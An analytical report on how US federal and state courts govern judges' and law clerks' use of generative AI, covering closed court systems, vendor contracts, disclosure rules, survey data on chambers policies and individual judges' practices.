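New Jersey's state courts have a closed system. MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* describes a tool that uses a publicly available language model but runs inside the judiciary's own infrastructure. It is meant for uploading and querying internal documents, and only authenticated court users can reach it. The courts began with 11 participants in early 2025. Such a system keeps all three documents away from the public, but it also needs barriers inside the court. A clerk in one chambers should not receive an answer that draws on another chambers' draft opinion, and most court employees should not see a cooperator's name.

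| Material | Consumer chatbot | Contracted research database | Closed court system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed filing | Keep out | Only if the contract and the court both allow sealed material | Suitable if access is limited to people entitled to see it |
| Draft opinion | Keep out | Only if the vendor cannot keep or read it | Suitable if other chambers cannot see it |
| Public brief | Little risk from the document, more from the questions | Suitable if the court allows uploads | Suitable |

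Ho and Martin list the terms they would want in any court contract with an AI company. The company could not retain data or use it to train models, and it would have to limit its employees' access to prompts and report security incidents. The contract would also ban behavioral profiling of users and require notice when a model changes significantly. If the judiciary's research contracts contain such terms, publishing them would give judges a much firmer basis for deciding what to upload.

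### The decision pending in March 2026

By the Judicial Conference's session of March 10, 2026, the Committee on Court Administration and Case Management had begun consulting five other committees about whether to enable generative AI in the judiciary's research products. The five committees were Budget, Codes of Conduct, Defender Services, Information Technology, and the Judicial Branch.

The question seems to have reached the committee only recently. When the Judicial Conference met in September 2025, neither the committee's report nor the Budget Committee's mentioned AI research tools. The judiciary had already signed both contracts by then, so it bought the right to use these features before its committees had decided whether anyone should use them.

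Federal public defenders share the Thomson Reuters contract with the courts, so enabling CoCounsel for everyone would also give it to lawyers who argue before the judges using it. That is no reason to refuse, but the system would have to prevent the court from seeing defenders' prompts about their clients. The Defender Services Committee had already received an update on how appointed defense lawyers use AI research tools.

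The Budget Committee discussed a separate problem, the "long-term" cost of enabling AI in the research contracts across the whole judiciary, but its report gives no figure. The timing was poor because funding shortfalls had delayed payments to appointed defense lawyers and their service providers for four months, and many lawyers had left the program or stopped taking new cases. The judiciary could probably enable an AI feature for a year without much trouble, but giving it up at renewal would be difficult once thousands of clerks depended on it.

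Stanford offers a rough comparison. It runs an internal site where people can try models from several companies under contracts that protect their data. Ho and Martin, who both work or study there, put the model costs at tens of thousands of dollars a month for nearly 40,000 people, which is more people than the Thomson Reuters contract covers. They say the site also takes one or two full-time engineers and some part-time help. The courts would likely pay more per user because of their security needs, and the site does not replace a legal database. Still, based on these figures, the judiciary could probably afford a basic closed system. Ho and Martin propose starting a court version with public records only, which would postpone the hardest questions about sealed filings and drafts.

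Later accounts leave it unclear what the committee decided. In August 2026, Ho and Martin listed the AI products in legal research platforms among judges' existing options but did not mention the committee. InternetUA's September summary of Judge Thomas's remarks does not mention a decision on the research products.

### Why some judges had tools that others lacked

Westlaw's AI research was the tool judges most often reported using in the Northwestern survey. Yet one judge wrote that approved AI tools in the judiciary were "basically nil," and another wrote that using AI on Lexis or Westlaw was "not yet allowed." Three months after the survey, the committee reported that it had not yet decided whether to enable such features.

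The judge who wrote "basically nil" then wrote, "I personally use available tools through Westlaw." The two statements are consistent if the judge considered Westlaw's AI available but not approved. The judge did not explain how they had access to it, and the survey had no question about that.

One judge told Jaitley and colleagues that approved tools were still reserved for "certain judges or districts" in a pilot program. The judge planned to use them once the district had access and training. Another judge had let law clerks join a trial of CoCounsel. Afterward, the team agreed that the risks outweighed the benefits, and the judge banned AI for case research and decisions. In a third chambers, only the judge had "official access" to AI tools.

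Little information about these pilots is public. Conrad's letter does not mention them. When Drutz-Hannahs spoke to FedScoop in May 2025, the AO was still asking courts what they needed, and the example given of a possible use was a chatbot to answer the public's questions after hours. In April 2025, Bloomberg Law had reported that judges and staff were trying AI for routine administrative tasks. None of these sources names the courts piloting research tools or gives the pilots' results.

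A small pilot could not account for all the reported use. If the respondents were typical, the 43 who had used Westlaw's AI research would correspond to about 670 active judges. Judges in a pilot may have been more likely to answer a survey about AI, which would inflate that estimate, but probably not enough for a small pilot to explain it. The Budget Committee's reference to enabling the tools "judiciary-wide" may mean that some courts already had them and the question was whether to extend them to everyone.

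Local purchases or approvals could also explain some of the variation, since courts do adopt AI tools of their own. Thomas said in September 2026 that the Ninth Circuit had used AI to turn handwritten filings into readable text, according to InternetUA. People without lawyers had filed 49% of that court's appeals the year before, often by hand. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits also used AI to check tens of thousands of appeal documents against procedural and technical requirements. But these uses are clerical, and the AO negotiates the Westlaw contract nationally, so they provide little evidence about who could use Westlaw's AI features in December 2025.

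Personal accounts are a better explanation for the use of ChatGPT, because anyone can open one for free. They probably matter less for Westlaw, which is expensive, though a judge who teaches at a law school might have a login through the school. A judge using a personal account on their own phone could bypass the controls a court places on its computers, regardless of which tools the court has approved. The technology committee told the Judicial Conference that it had discussed options for expanding a program of authorized personal devices.

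Judges also had different ideas of what counts as AI. Three years before ChatGPT, Thomson Reuters (2019) announced an earlier contract with the AO, saying that more than 20,000 people in the judiciary would have Westlaw Edge, which it described as an "AI-driven" search platform. The survey option, "Westlaw AI-Assisted or Deep Research," refers to newer features, but a judge who had used "AI" on Westlaw for years could easily have selected it. The committee's permission concerned only generative AI, so such a judge would not have needed it.

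That explanation fits less well for the judges who reported using CoCounsel, a generative assistant. Some may have had access through product trials, and others may only have seen the name, since Thomson Reuters sells a version of its database as "Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel." Most likely, some judges had access and others labeled their tools loosely. A future survey could distinguish these cases by asking who provided the tool and whether it wrote an answer or only returned search results.

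### New York's binding rules

New York's state courts took a firmer approach. Their advisory committee on AI had been working on a policy since April 2024, according to *A Code of Artificial Conduct*. The resulting *Interim Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (New York State Unified Court System, 2025) includes mandatory rules for both judges and staff. The rules cover everything done on a court-owned device and all court work done on any other device.

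Users may choose only from generative AI products that the courts' technology division has approved, and they must complete a training course first. They may not enter confidential or private information, or upload any document filed in court, even a public one, to a program that does not run on a "private model." The policy defines that as a model that the court system controls and that shares no data with a public one.

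The policy bans entering even public briefs into public chatbots, for two reasons. A court may later seal the case, or the parties may have failed to redact sensitive details, and entering the document into a chatbot would make the exposure permanent. The benefit is small for most briefs, but a clerk can follow a flat ban without guessing which documents might cause trouble later.

Approval of a product does not by itself settle which documents court staff may enter into it. The free version of ChatGPT is on the approved list, so a New York clerk may use it to draft a speech, but may not give it any of the three documents in the earlier example. The data rules would allow all three in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which runs inside the courts' own Microsoft account and is listed as a private tool. The fuller Microsoft 365 Copilot was approved but unavailable in October 2025.

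Approval means only that a product is technologically safe, and a judge or supervisor may still forbid staff to use it for a particular task. The policy also advises that general-purpose AI is unsuitable for legal research and writing, even when the model is private. A clerk who has Copilot Chat draft an opinion could therefore follow every data rule and still go against that advice.

The gap in the policy that would matter most to federal judges concerns legal research tools. The October 2025 list contains no Westlaw or Lexis product, so the approved-products rule, read literally, bars their generative features. But the policy also tells people to verify the output of AI features in "established legal research platforms," which implies that they use them. Even if the courts added those products to the list, a clerk might still be unable to upload a filed brief to them, because a vendor's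 database might not be "under UCS control" (UCS is the court system).

An omission of that kind has different consequences under binding rules than under advice. A New York clerk who uses Westlaw's AI may be violating the policy, although the policy itself sets no penalty. A federal clerk who does the same has only a recommendation to consider, unless the judge or the local court has made a rule. New York's courts can fix the omission by adding a line to the appendix, which users are supposed to check regularly because the list will change.

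## Whether judges should disclose their use of AI

Federal judges have no national duty to disclose their use of AI. According to Conrad's letter for the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the interim guidance recommends only that users consider whether to disclose AI use and to whom. It also asks them to consider whether a disclosure practice fits with local rules, professional obligations, confidentiality and "protecting the integrity of the Judiciary." That last factor can support either choice, since a judge might disclose AI use to keep the public's trust or say nothing because disclosure could make a sound ruling look suspect.

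The Northwestern survey had no question on disclosure, so it gives no indication of how many judges who used AI told the parties.

### Telling the judge, the parties or the public

A law clerk can disclose AI use to the judge, a judge can disclose it to the parties, and a court can disclose it to the public. These disclosures serve different purposes, and a judge can reasonably require one without making the others.

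Telling the judge that part of a draft came from a chatbot takes a clerk almost no effort, and it allows the judge to look harder for invented quotations and to tell the parties. Strict bans may discourage clerks from speaking up. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues that anyone in chambers caught using AI would probably lose their job, which gives a clerk who has broken the rule a strong reason to hide it. The intern in Neals's chambers worked under a ban on generative AI and did not disclose the use of ChatGPT.

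A judge can tell the parties about the AI use before ruling and invite comments, or can disclose it in the ruling itself. Parties who learn of it only from the ruling can respond only by asking the judge to reconsider or by appealing.

A court can publish a list of its AI tools and the tasks it uses them for, which informs the public without discussing any case. Daily Journal's *Beyond chatbots* argues that courts should disclose what their legal AI products can do and what safeguards apply to them. By April 2026, the federal courts had published little of this information at the national level. The interim guidance was unpublished, and the website the task force was considering would share information within the judiciary.

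### What judges require of lawyers

Many judges have firmer rules on AI for the people who appear before them. In 2023, Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first standing order on AI in court filings, according to National Law Review's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025). Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* reported that, by February 2024, about 2% of the more than 1,600 district and magistrate judges had issued a total of 23 orders.

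The most recent count comes from the law firm Ropes & Gray's online tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*. On June 22, 2026, it had 145 entries under "Requires Disclosure and/or Verification" and five under "Prohibits Use of AI." The number of federal standing orders that require disclosure is probably well below 145, because the tracker also covers state courts and decisions in individual cases, and some entries may require lawyers to check AI output without requiring them to disclose it.

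The orders have different requirements. The examples below come from Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* and *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, its article on the divided scholars, and a blog post by Yeary (2026).

| Judge or court | What the filer must do |
|---|---|
| Leslie Kobayashi, Hawaii | Disclose in the document that they used generative AI |
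| Kai Scott, Pennsylvania | Disclose generative AI use and certify that the citations are accurate |
| José Arteaga, magistrate judge | Identify the AI-generated parts, name the tools and certify that someone has checked every citation |
| Phillip Caraballo, Middle District of Pennsylvania | Certify that they have checked the accuracy of any AI-generated part |
| Western District of North Carolina | Certify with each brief that they did not use AI to help prepare it |

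Holding lawyers to disclosure rules that judges do not apply to themselves has some justification. A lawyer's disclosure warns the judge and the other side to check the citations before anyone relies on them, and the judge can punish a lawyer who lies. The losing party can appeal a judge's mistake whether or not AI caused it. But a fake case does more damage in an opinion than in a brief. A judge who wants lawyers to disclose AI use so that fake cases are caught will find it hard to explain why the parties should not get the same warning.

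Some courts have decided against requiring even lawyers to disclose their use of AI. In November 2023, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the proposal in June 2024, after many lawyers commented that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026). Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Illinois, withdrew an AI order after almost a year because he considered it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, Law360 reported.

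Judges are already responsible for the accuracy of their rulings, so the lawyers' objection also applies to them. It is a good argument against a disclosure rule meant to prevent mistakes, but not against one meant to let the parties respond to something the judge learned from a chatbot.

### Judge Newsom's two concurrences

Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, disclosed much more about his own AI use than these orders require of lawyers. He did so in two 2024 concurrences, which are separate opinions by a judge who agrees with the court's result.

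The first case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, was about insurance coverage for a man who had installed an in-ground trampoline. The parties disputed whether the work was "landscaping." Dictionaries did not settle the question for Newsom, so he wondered aloud how ChatGPT would answer it, and a law clerk asked. ChatGPT gave a general definition that covered both aesthetic and practical changes to land. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, it answered that it could be part of landscaping. Newsom then put both questions to Google's Bard.

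*Eleventh Circuit Judge Admits to Using ChatGPT to Help Decide a Case* (Losey, 2024) reprinted Judge Newsom's concurrence, including an appendix with the questions put to AI and the answers. Newsom recommended this full disclosure as "a best practice" and noted that judges seldom explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another.

The appendix also lets readers check Newsom's summary. He wrote that both chatbots' answers indicated that the work "just might be" landscaping. Bard's full answer was that the trampoline counted as landscaping under a broad definition but not a narrower one, and that it was a matter of opinion. Readers who saw only the summary could easily think the chatbots agreed more than they did.

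Snell had said in his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment. The court treated the application as part of the policy under Alabama law, so he lost without a ruling on what "landscaping" meant. ChatGPT therefore did not help decide the outcome, despite Losey's title.

The second case, *United States v. Deleon*, concerned whether an armed robber had "physically restrained" a victim, which would increase his sentence. Newsom agreed that the court's precedents required the increase, though he thought those precedents were wrong. While researching the phrase, he asked the chatbot Claude the same question twice and got slightly different answers. That worried him, so he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each. The wording varied, but the answers consistently described the use of tangible force, either by touching someone or with an object such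 as handcuffs.

The opinion (Eleventh Circuit, 2024) gives the model versions and the date of the queries, August 9, 2024. Newsom also admitted that he had asked Claude the second time in the same chat, so the first exchange might have affected the answer. These details let others repeat or criticize the test, which they could not do if he had written only that he had used AI. But a test can quickly become impossible to repeat, as happened when Google replaced Bard before the first concurrence came out.

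Newsom's disclosures were easier to make than most. He was arguing that judges should consider using chatbots, so the transcripts supported his argument, and neither case's outcome depended on them. He also published the chatbots' answers with the decisions, so the parties could not respond to them before the court ruled.

A judge who discloses AI use can also expect criticism that a judge who keeps quiet about it would avoid. In *The invisible co-judge*, Mixon (2025), a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, wrote that two appellate opinions acknowledging the use of ChatGPT had opened a "Pandora's box" of questions.

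### The case for disclosure

The arguments for and against disclosure depend heavily on what the AI did. Consider three examples:

- **A research query.** A clerk asks a Westlaw AI feature for cases on late filings, reads the results and cites two of them.
- **A background section.** AI drafts the factual background of an opinion from the parties' filings, and a clerk checks it against the record.
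- **The meaning of a word.** A judge asks a chatbot what a word in a contract ordinarily means and relies on the answer in the ruling.

Parties can contest outside information only if they know about it. The Sedona guidelines, *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, warn that a judge who gets information or advice from AI risks relying on material that the parties had no chance to rebut. The Code of Conduct's limits on outside communications address the same risk. With the research query, the parties can read and dispute the cited cases, however the clerk found them. The background section should contain nothing from outside the record, and lawyers who know the case will probably notice if it does. But the parties cannot look up the chatbot's definition, and a lawyer who knew the judge's question might show that rewording it slightly produces a different answer.

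Although the Sedona guidelines identify the risk, they do not tell judges to inform the parties. They say only that users may have to disclose AI use under local rules, "consistent with their obligation to avoid ex parte communication." An ex parte communication is one about a case that leaves out at least one party. The guidelines do not say whether a judge should tell the parties when the court has no disclosure rule.

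Disclosure can also help people trace errors. In the cases before Judges Neals and Wingate, lawyers spotted the mistakes long before the judges explained that AI was involved. Anyone can check whether a case produced by a research query is fake by looking it up, so a notice would reveal only the likely cause. A notice on a background section would be more useful because it might prompt lawyers to look for missing facts as well as wrong ones. For both uses, it would be better if the clerk told the judge about the AI use before the ruling was issued. To trace an error in a chatbot's definition, people would need the exact question, the model and the date, as in Newsom's second concurrence.

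The public has its own interest in disclosure. Schlegel, the Louisiana appeals judge, told the ABA Journal that having a human being struggle through a decision is "part of the social contract." People cannot tell whether courts are keeping to that contract unless they know how courts use AI. For research queries and background sections, people would learn more from a published list of tools and permitted tasks than from a standard sentence at the end of each opinion. If a ruling relies on a chatbot for the meaning of a word, the opinion should include the exchange, because other judges may follow the opinion's reasoning.

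### The case against disclosure

Judges deliberate in private so that they can try out ideas and change their minds. A record of a judge's questions to an AI tool could show that the judge once leaned the other way, and the losing party might use it on appeal. This concern is real for a research query if the clerk asked for cases supporting one side, but a request for a neutral background section reveals much less. In either case, chambers could name the tool and the task without releasing the questions. Confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold the chatbot's definition, because the definition is one of the reasons for the ruling and the parties should be able to read those reasons.

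Judges also do not usually disclose what their law clerks do, as Daily Journal acknowledges. Nobody expects a judge to disclose that a clerk found the cases or wrote the background section. If the judge reviews AI's work just as carefully, disclosing it seems equally unnecessary. The comparison fails when a judge uses AI as evidence of what a word means, because a judge would not cite a clerk's personal sense of "landscaping" as evidence of how people use the term. If the clerk had asked 30 strangers, the parties would expect to know who they were and what the clerk had asked.

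A more practical objection is that ordinary research software now contains AI. UNC Law Library notes that Lexis and Westlaw have used AI to order search results for decades, so a lawyer who must disclose any "use of AI" may not know they have anything to disclose. Judges would have the same problem, which may be why some gave contradictory answers about their own AI use in the Northwestern survey. If chambers had to disclose every AI-assisted search, readers would soon ignore the notice, because it would appear on nearly every opinion or depend on what each clerk counted as AI. The objection is weaker when a clerk asks AI to draft an opinion's background section, because the clerk knows they used AI, and it hardly applies when a judge asks a chatbot to define a word.

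Daily Journal proposes that judges consider disclosure particularly when their AI use goes beyond what litigants might reasonably expect. That seems a sensible line. Most litigants would expect chambers to search a legal database, and many would probably accept an AI-drafted summary of undisputed facts if a person had checked it, but few would expect a chatbot to help decide what their contract means. For that use, requiring disclosure would be better than advising judges to consider it, and the judge should tell the parties before ruling, while they can still ask the chatbot their own questions.

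## Policies of individual courts and chambers

Without a binding national policy, law clerks in April 2026 mainly followed whatever rules their own judge had set, and those rules varied widely. When Jaitley and colleagues asked judges about their policy on AI use in their chambers, the most common answer was that AI was permitted, but barely a quarter of the judges gave that answer.

| Policy for others in chambers | Judges (of 108) | Share |
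|---|---|---|
| Permitted | 28 | 25.9% |
| No official policy | 26 | 24.1% |
| Formally prohibited | 22 | 20.4% |
| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 19 | 17.6% |
| Permitted and encouraged | 8 | 7.4% |
| No one works in chambers | 5 | 4.6% |

One in three judges (36 of 108) permitted AI use in chambers, which is the paper's headline finding, but slightly more (41) discouraged or prohibited it. About 45% of judges believed that nobody else in their chambers used AI, more than twice the share who had formally prohibited it, so formal bans explain only part of the non-use.

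The answers differed by type of judge:

| Type of judge | Permitted, with or without encouragement | Formally prohibited | No official policy | Discouraged, or no staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District (42) | 14 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Magistrate (30) | 12 | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Bankruptcy (30) | 9 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
| Court of appeals (6) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Bankruptcy judges, the most frequent users of AI in the survey, seldom banned it, but a third of them had no official policy. Magistrate judges were more divided, with 12 allowing AI and 8 banning it. These groups are small. Two bankruptcy judges reported a ban, compared with the eight or so who would have if they had banned AI at the same rate as district judges. That difference of about six judges accounts for one of the widest gaps in the table. A gap at least that wide would occur by chance about 6% of the time if the two types of judge did not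 differ.

### What the labels hide

Forty judges commented on how they or their staff used AI. Half of the judges who permitted AI commented, but only 6 of the 22 who prohibited it did, so the comments cover permissive chambers more fully.

The comments show that a judge's label is a poor guide to the actual rule. One judge who "formally prohibited" AI let clerks use it for legal research on Westlaw. Another said it was fine for a birthday poem but not for casework. A judge with "no official policy" did not allow staff to draft court documents or conduct legal analysis with AI. One of the eight judges who encouraged AI had a firm rule against using it to write orders, opinions or communications.

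The judges' comments show much more agreement when sorted by task. Each count below includes only comments that mentioned that task, and a few of those comments could be read differently.

| Task | Comments allowing or describing it | Comments ruling it out |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 13 | 3 |
| Summarizing documents or hearings | 4 | 0 |
| Drafting court documents | 0 | 7 |
| Deciding cases | 0 | 2 |

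Three other judges banned AI from casework altogether. Another judge let anyone use it for any purpose as long as the result was correct.

Judges who allowed AI for legal research usually attached conditions. Several required clerks to verify everything, some limited them to Westlaw or Lexis, and others treated AI only as a starting point. One judge insisted that any work clerks submitted "must reflect their own efforts." Another described a clerk who used only AI that cited its sources and treated it like "an eager 1st year law grad." Chambers also used AI to get background on unfamiliar subjects such as controlled substances and investigative techniques.

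Fewer comments addressed using AI for summaries, and none specifically objected to it. One judge discouraged using AI for legal analysis but encouraged using it to summarize data, and another used it to summarize and transcribe hearings. The lack of objections is a little surprising, because an omission from a summary is harder to catch than a fake case.

The seven comments against drafting came from judges in all five policy groups, from "permitted and encouraged" to "formally prohibited." In answer to another question, however, two judges said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases. Many chambers were stricter about drafting than the interim guidance as Conrad described it, because his letter does not mention the subject. Only two comments ruled out letting AI decide cases, probably because most judges thought it too obvious to mention.

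### The trouble with "discouraged"

Jaitley and colleagues concede that the option "discouraged but not formally prohibited" was ambiguous, and note that some judges who chose it went on to describe permitted uses. They write that "Prohibited but no formal policy" would have been clearer.

Nine of the 19 judges who chose that option left comments. Five described ways staff used or could use AI, such as research with independent verification, or any use with special permission. One said chambers "absolutely" did not use it for research or for drafting orders and opinions. The other three said they did not use AI, had no access to it or were reluctant to try it.

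The proposed replacement would have suited the judge who wrote "absolutely," but it would have left the five with permitted uses without an accurate answer. The option combined how much AI use a judge allows with whether the judge has made a formal rule about it. Separate questions would have fixed the problem.

Because of this ambiguity, the share of surveyed judges who allowed staff to use AI could be anywhere from 33%, if all 19 judges had unwritten bans, to 51%, if all 19 allowed it for some tasks. The paper also reports that 41.7% of judges (45 of 108) had no official policy, including those who discouraged AI. The lack of an official policy does not necessarily mean that clerks were free to use AI as they liked.

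### Judge Goddard's written rules

Few federal judges had made their chambers policies public. When Schlegel, a state judge, released his ten-phase guide in September 2025, Legal Tech Monitor (2025) described it as likely the first public framework for AI use in judicial chambers.

Allison Goddard, the California magistrate judge who co-wrote the Sedona guidelines, provides a rare federal example. Her *Chambers Guidelines for Use of Generative AI* (Goddard, 2025) sets one page of mandatory rules for law clerks and externs, who are law students working in chambers. It is dated August 12, 2025, twelve days after the interim guidance went out. The American Law Institute offers it as a download with *Using Generative AI in Chambers*, a November 2025 webinar in which she took part.

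Clerks and externs may use only generative AI tools that Goddard has approved. When they submit work to her, they must tell her if they used such a tool and be ready to explain how. They need her express permission before uploading sealed material, material subject to a motion to seal, or personal information such as Social Security numbers and victims' names. They are responsible for verifying the output. Before giving her a draft order, they must also run it through a checking program, such as Westlaw Quick Check, to confirm that it contains no hallucinated authorities.

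These rules cover largely the same topics as the interim guidance but make its recommendations mandatory. The rule on checking draft orders is especially useful because it applies whether or not anyone used AI. It should catch a fake case that a clerk copied from a lawyer's brief, which a rule limited to AI-assisted work would miss.

The guidelines are less specific about which tasks AI may do. They state that AI should assist human judgment, not replace it, but they do not prohibit using it to draft. A clerk could apparently have an approved tool write a draft order, provided the clerk checked it and told Goddard. The upload rule does not mention draft rulings, so their secrecy depends on the clerks' general duty of confidentiality and on which tools Goddard approves.

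Goddard's guidelines are addressed to her staff, not to her. The ABA Journal reports that she often uses AI to create case timelines and to summarize transcripts for settlement conferences. A mistake in such a summary could distort the negotiations, but it would not become part of a ruling, and the parties would be in a good position to correct it.

### Judge Braswell's limits

Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, wrote in *Judges On AI* (2026) that AI does not evaluate evidence, draft judicial opinions or recommend outcomes in her chambers. She also prohibits uploading confidential or sensitive information to open systems. Butler reports in *Reimagining justice* that Braswell keeps work and personal accounts separate, removes identifying details from prompts and bars her clerks from delegating core functions to AI. These accounts describe her policy without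 reproducing it, so the full text may contain exceptions.

An AI-drafted opinion would break Braswell's rules, but Goddard's written guidelines might allow one. The judges' rules differ even though both hold the same kind of office and have thought about AI more than most of their colleagues.

In every case with a self-represented litigant, Braswell offers a plain-language summary of her written decisions, which she writes without AI. But if she has 15 minutes at a hearing to explain something complicated, she uses AI to help put legal terms into ordinary speech. The distinction makes some sense, because the written decision remains the official statement of her reasons. But a litigant without a lawyer may rely mostly on what the judge said at the hearing, so that explanation needs checking too.

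She set up a project in an AI tool for looking up procedure and gave it the federal civil rules, standing orders and the local rules of her district. She instructed the tool to answer only from a rule, cite that rule every time and indicate when it had no answer. This avoids relying on the model's memory, which she considers unreliable for legal rules. She can easily check an answer by opening the cited rule, but the tool could still miss an exception elsewhere.

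Braswell considers AI riskiest on subjects she knows little about, because she is less likely to notice a mistake. That is a problem for the surveyed chambers that use AI mainly to get started on unfamiliar legal issues. Braswell uses it to prepare for testimony by technical experts, such as digital forensics specialists, but she asks only for a primer and avoids questions that the expert is supposed to answer. The expert and the lawyers can correct any misunderstanding at the hearing. A clerk learning an unfamiliar area of law from a chatbot has nobody to correct them and needs to follow up with conventional research.

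She also forms a preliminary view before using AI and verifies information afterward, just as she studies a case before reading a clerk's memo on it. Like Schlegel's procedure, this lets her test the tool's answer against her own view. She worries about subtle bias as well as invented cases. Butler quotes her example of an employment discrimination case, in which a tool may draw more on articles written from the employer's side because large firms publish more. She therefore asks for contrary views. That could help, but a judge still has to know the subject well enough to see which views are missing.

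Braswell argues that a "no use" policy is much riskier than a "limited use" policy because hundreds of millions of people use AI, often without their employers' knowledge. The intern who used ChatGPT in Neals's chambers despite a ban is an example of what worries her. Still, a clerk willing to hide AI use under a ban could also hide a forbidden use under a limited policy. Her argument depends on whether permission makes clerks more candid. The survey cannot show this because some judges did not know what their staff were doing. A judge who keeps a ban should at least check drafts as if someone had used AI anyway.

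### Policies for a whole court

A court-wide policy would reduce some of these differences for clerks. Two survey comments suggest that such policies existed. One judge permitted AI "consistent with court policy," and another wrote that "we have adopted strict guidelines" for employees and law clerks, though "we" may have meant only that judge's chambers. Neither comment identifies the court.

According to materials from the Northeast Bankruptcy Conference (2025), most federal circuits, including the First Circuit, and some districts had established task forces or working groups on AI in legal proceedings. Braswell co-chairs an AI committee in the District of Colorado. Courts with such groups have not necessarily adopted rules, and AI in legal proceedings includes its use in lawyers' filings and evidence as well as in chambers.

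Federal courts' internal AI policies are hard to find publicly, but the local courts of Washington, D.C. (the DC Courts), which were not part of the survey, have published theirs. It covers judicial officers, employees, contractors and volunteers whenever they do court business or use court information, and it applies to all kinds of AI, not just generative AI.

The D.C. policy exempts AI tools that the courts have contracted for or developed themselves, so only later rules, if any, would cover them. If a federal court adopted a similar exemption, its policy could leave out Westlaw's AI research, the tool that judges in the survey most often reported using. A court can address security by vetting a product before buying it, but clerks still need to know whether to use the product for drafting and how to check its answers.

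Publishing such policies would place little burden on courts. Lawyers would learn what happens to their sealed filings, and smaller courts could copy a good rule instead of writing their own. The internal website that FedScoop described would help other courts but not lawyers. A court might reasonably withhold details of its security systems, but that would not justify withholding a rule like Goddard's citation check.

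### "There are no standards right now"

Judge Rodriguez criticized the lack of national rules in 2026, telling MLex, "There are no standards right now." He said federal judges were operating on an "ad hoc basis" and complained that no one was giving them guidance.

The last two statements are wrong if taken literally, because the AO had already sent out its interim guidance and Rodriguez had co-written the Sedona guidelines. MLex's description of courts as having "no overarching guidance" is also inaccurate.

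Rodriguez's remark about standards is easier to defend. A standard in the usual sense would let a judge tell whether a particular tool or use is acceptable. The interim guidance, as far as Conrad's letter describes it, leaves those choices to each court, so a judge whose court has not made them could not learn from the guidance whether to upload a brief to CoCounsel. Rodriguez made the remark while pointing out that the 94 districts have "basically 94 independent IT departments," which suggests that he was thinking about vetting tools as much as about ethics.

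Judges differ on whether to use AI to draft opinions. Rodriguez told MLex that he does not use AI for any adjudicative tasks, but he sometimes has it draft a ruling after he has decided the case. Braswell does not let AI draft opinions. No binding rule settles whether adjudication includes writing the opinion, so both judges can claim to keep AI out of adjudication.

Judges may also have known little about the existing guidance. None of the comments Jaitley and colleagues published mentions it, although judges wrote them four months after its release. One judge noted that a task force "is looking into AI policies for the judiciary," but not that it had already issued guidance. Another, who thought AI could greatly benefit the courts, wrote of a "real need for clear guidelines, training and oversight." The survey had no question about the guidance, so judges may have read it without mentioning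 it, but their comments suggest that it had not settled the matter for them.

MLex reported that Rodriguez hoped to develop a generative AI tool for the Western District of Texas that other federal courts might later adopt. In August 2026, he, Goddard and three of their Sedona co-authors published another guide for judges and their chambers, according to eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge's Guide* (2026). The new guide is based on the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct, not the federal Code of Conduct, so it gives federal chambers more advice but doesn't fill the gap Rodriguez described.

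### Training and the judges' own forum

Judges' access to AI training also varied. Of the 108 judges who answered the question on training, 49 said that court administration had not provided any, and 17 were not sure whether it had. Training had been offered to 42 judges, of whom 31 attended.

The paper's summary gives the share of judges who had not been provided training as 45.5%, though 49 of 108 is 45.4%. The heading "AI Training Has Not Been Offered to Most Judges" is a bigger problem, because fewer than half of the judges said that. The heading is true only if one also counts the judges who weren't sure, some of whom may have missed an announcement.

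District judges were the least likely of the three larger groups to have attended, at 7 of 42, compared with 12 of 30 magistrate judges and 11 of 30 bankruptcy judges. Ten district judges did not know whether anyone had offered it.

The question covered only training from court administration, so judges could have learned about AI elsewhere. The National Center for State Courts offers state and federal judges a free training module, which Rodriguez took and recommended, Law360 reported. Goddard helped bring in experts to teach her colleagues. Judges who have banned AI and do not plan to use it are less likely to seek out such training.

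Training could also change chambers policies. The judge who expected to dismiss anyone caught using AI was willing to allow it in future if the team learned to use it judiciously, so the ban was partly a response to the lack of training. Courses on checking AI output might therefore lead some judges to relax their rules, though others could tighten theirs after a course on AI's failures.

In January 2026, Judges Braswell, Rodriguez and Schlegel founded a forum for judges, the Judicial Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which Rodriguez and Schlegel announced on January 23. According to Sherman's *Judicial AI Consortium Aims to Set the Record Straight*, Braswell conceived it after writing an AI newsletter that she felt offered only one judge's perspective. The ABA Journal's *New group focuses on judges' use of artificial intelligence* gave February 25 as the date of its first meeting.

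The Consortium admits only state and federal judges. Rodriguez told MLex that it holds an open forum roughly every quarter and excludes vendors. That independence is valuable because companies that sell AI to courts also help train judges. For example, the Thomson Reuters Institute, part of Westlaw's owner, launched an AI education program for judges with the National Center for State Courts in October 2025.

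By June 1, 2026, about 350 judges had joined the Consortium, and Thomson Reuters' *The Hon. Maritza Dominguez Braswell* later put the number at more than 400. These totals include state judges, so they do not show how many of the 1,738 active federal judges had joined. Membership is voluntary, and the Consortium has no authority to make rules for any court.

Braswell said that a judges-only group would allow "much more candid dialogue." Judges may well be more willing to admit mistakes or ask basic questions when no lawyers or vendors are listening. But a judge who learns a good rule there and adopts it in chambers does not have to publish it, so lawyers with cases before that judge may never hear of it.
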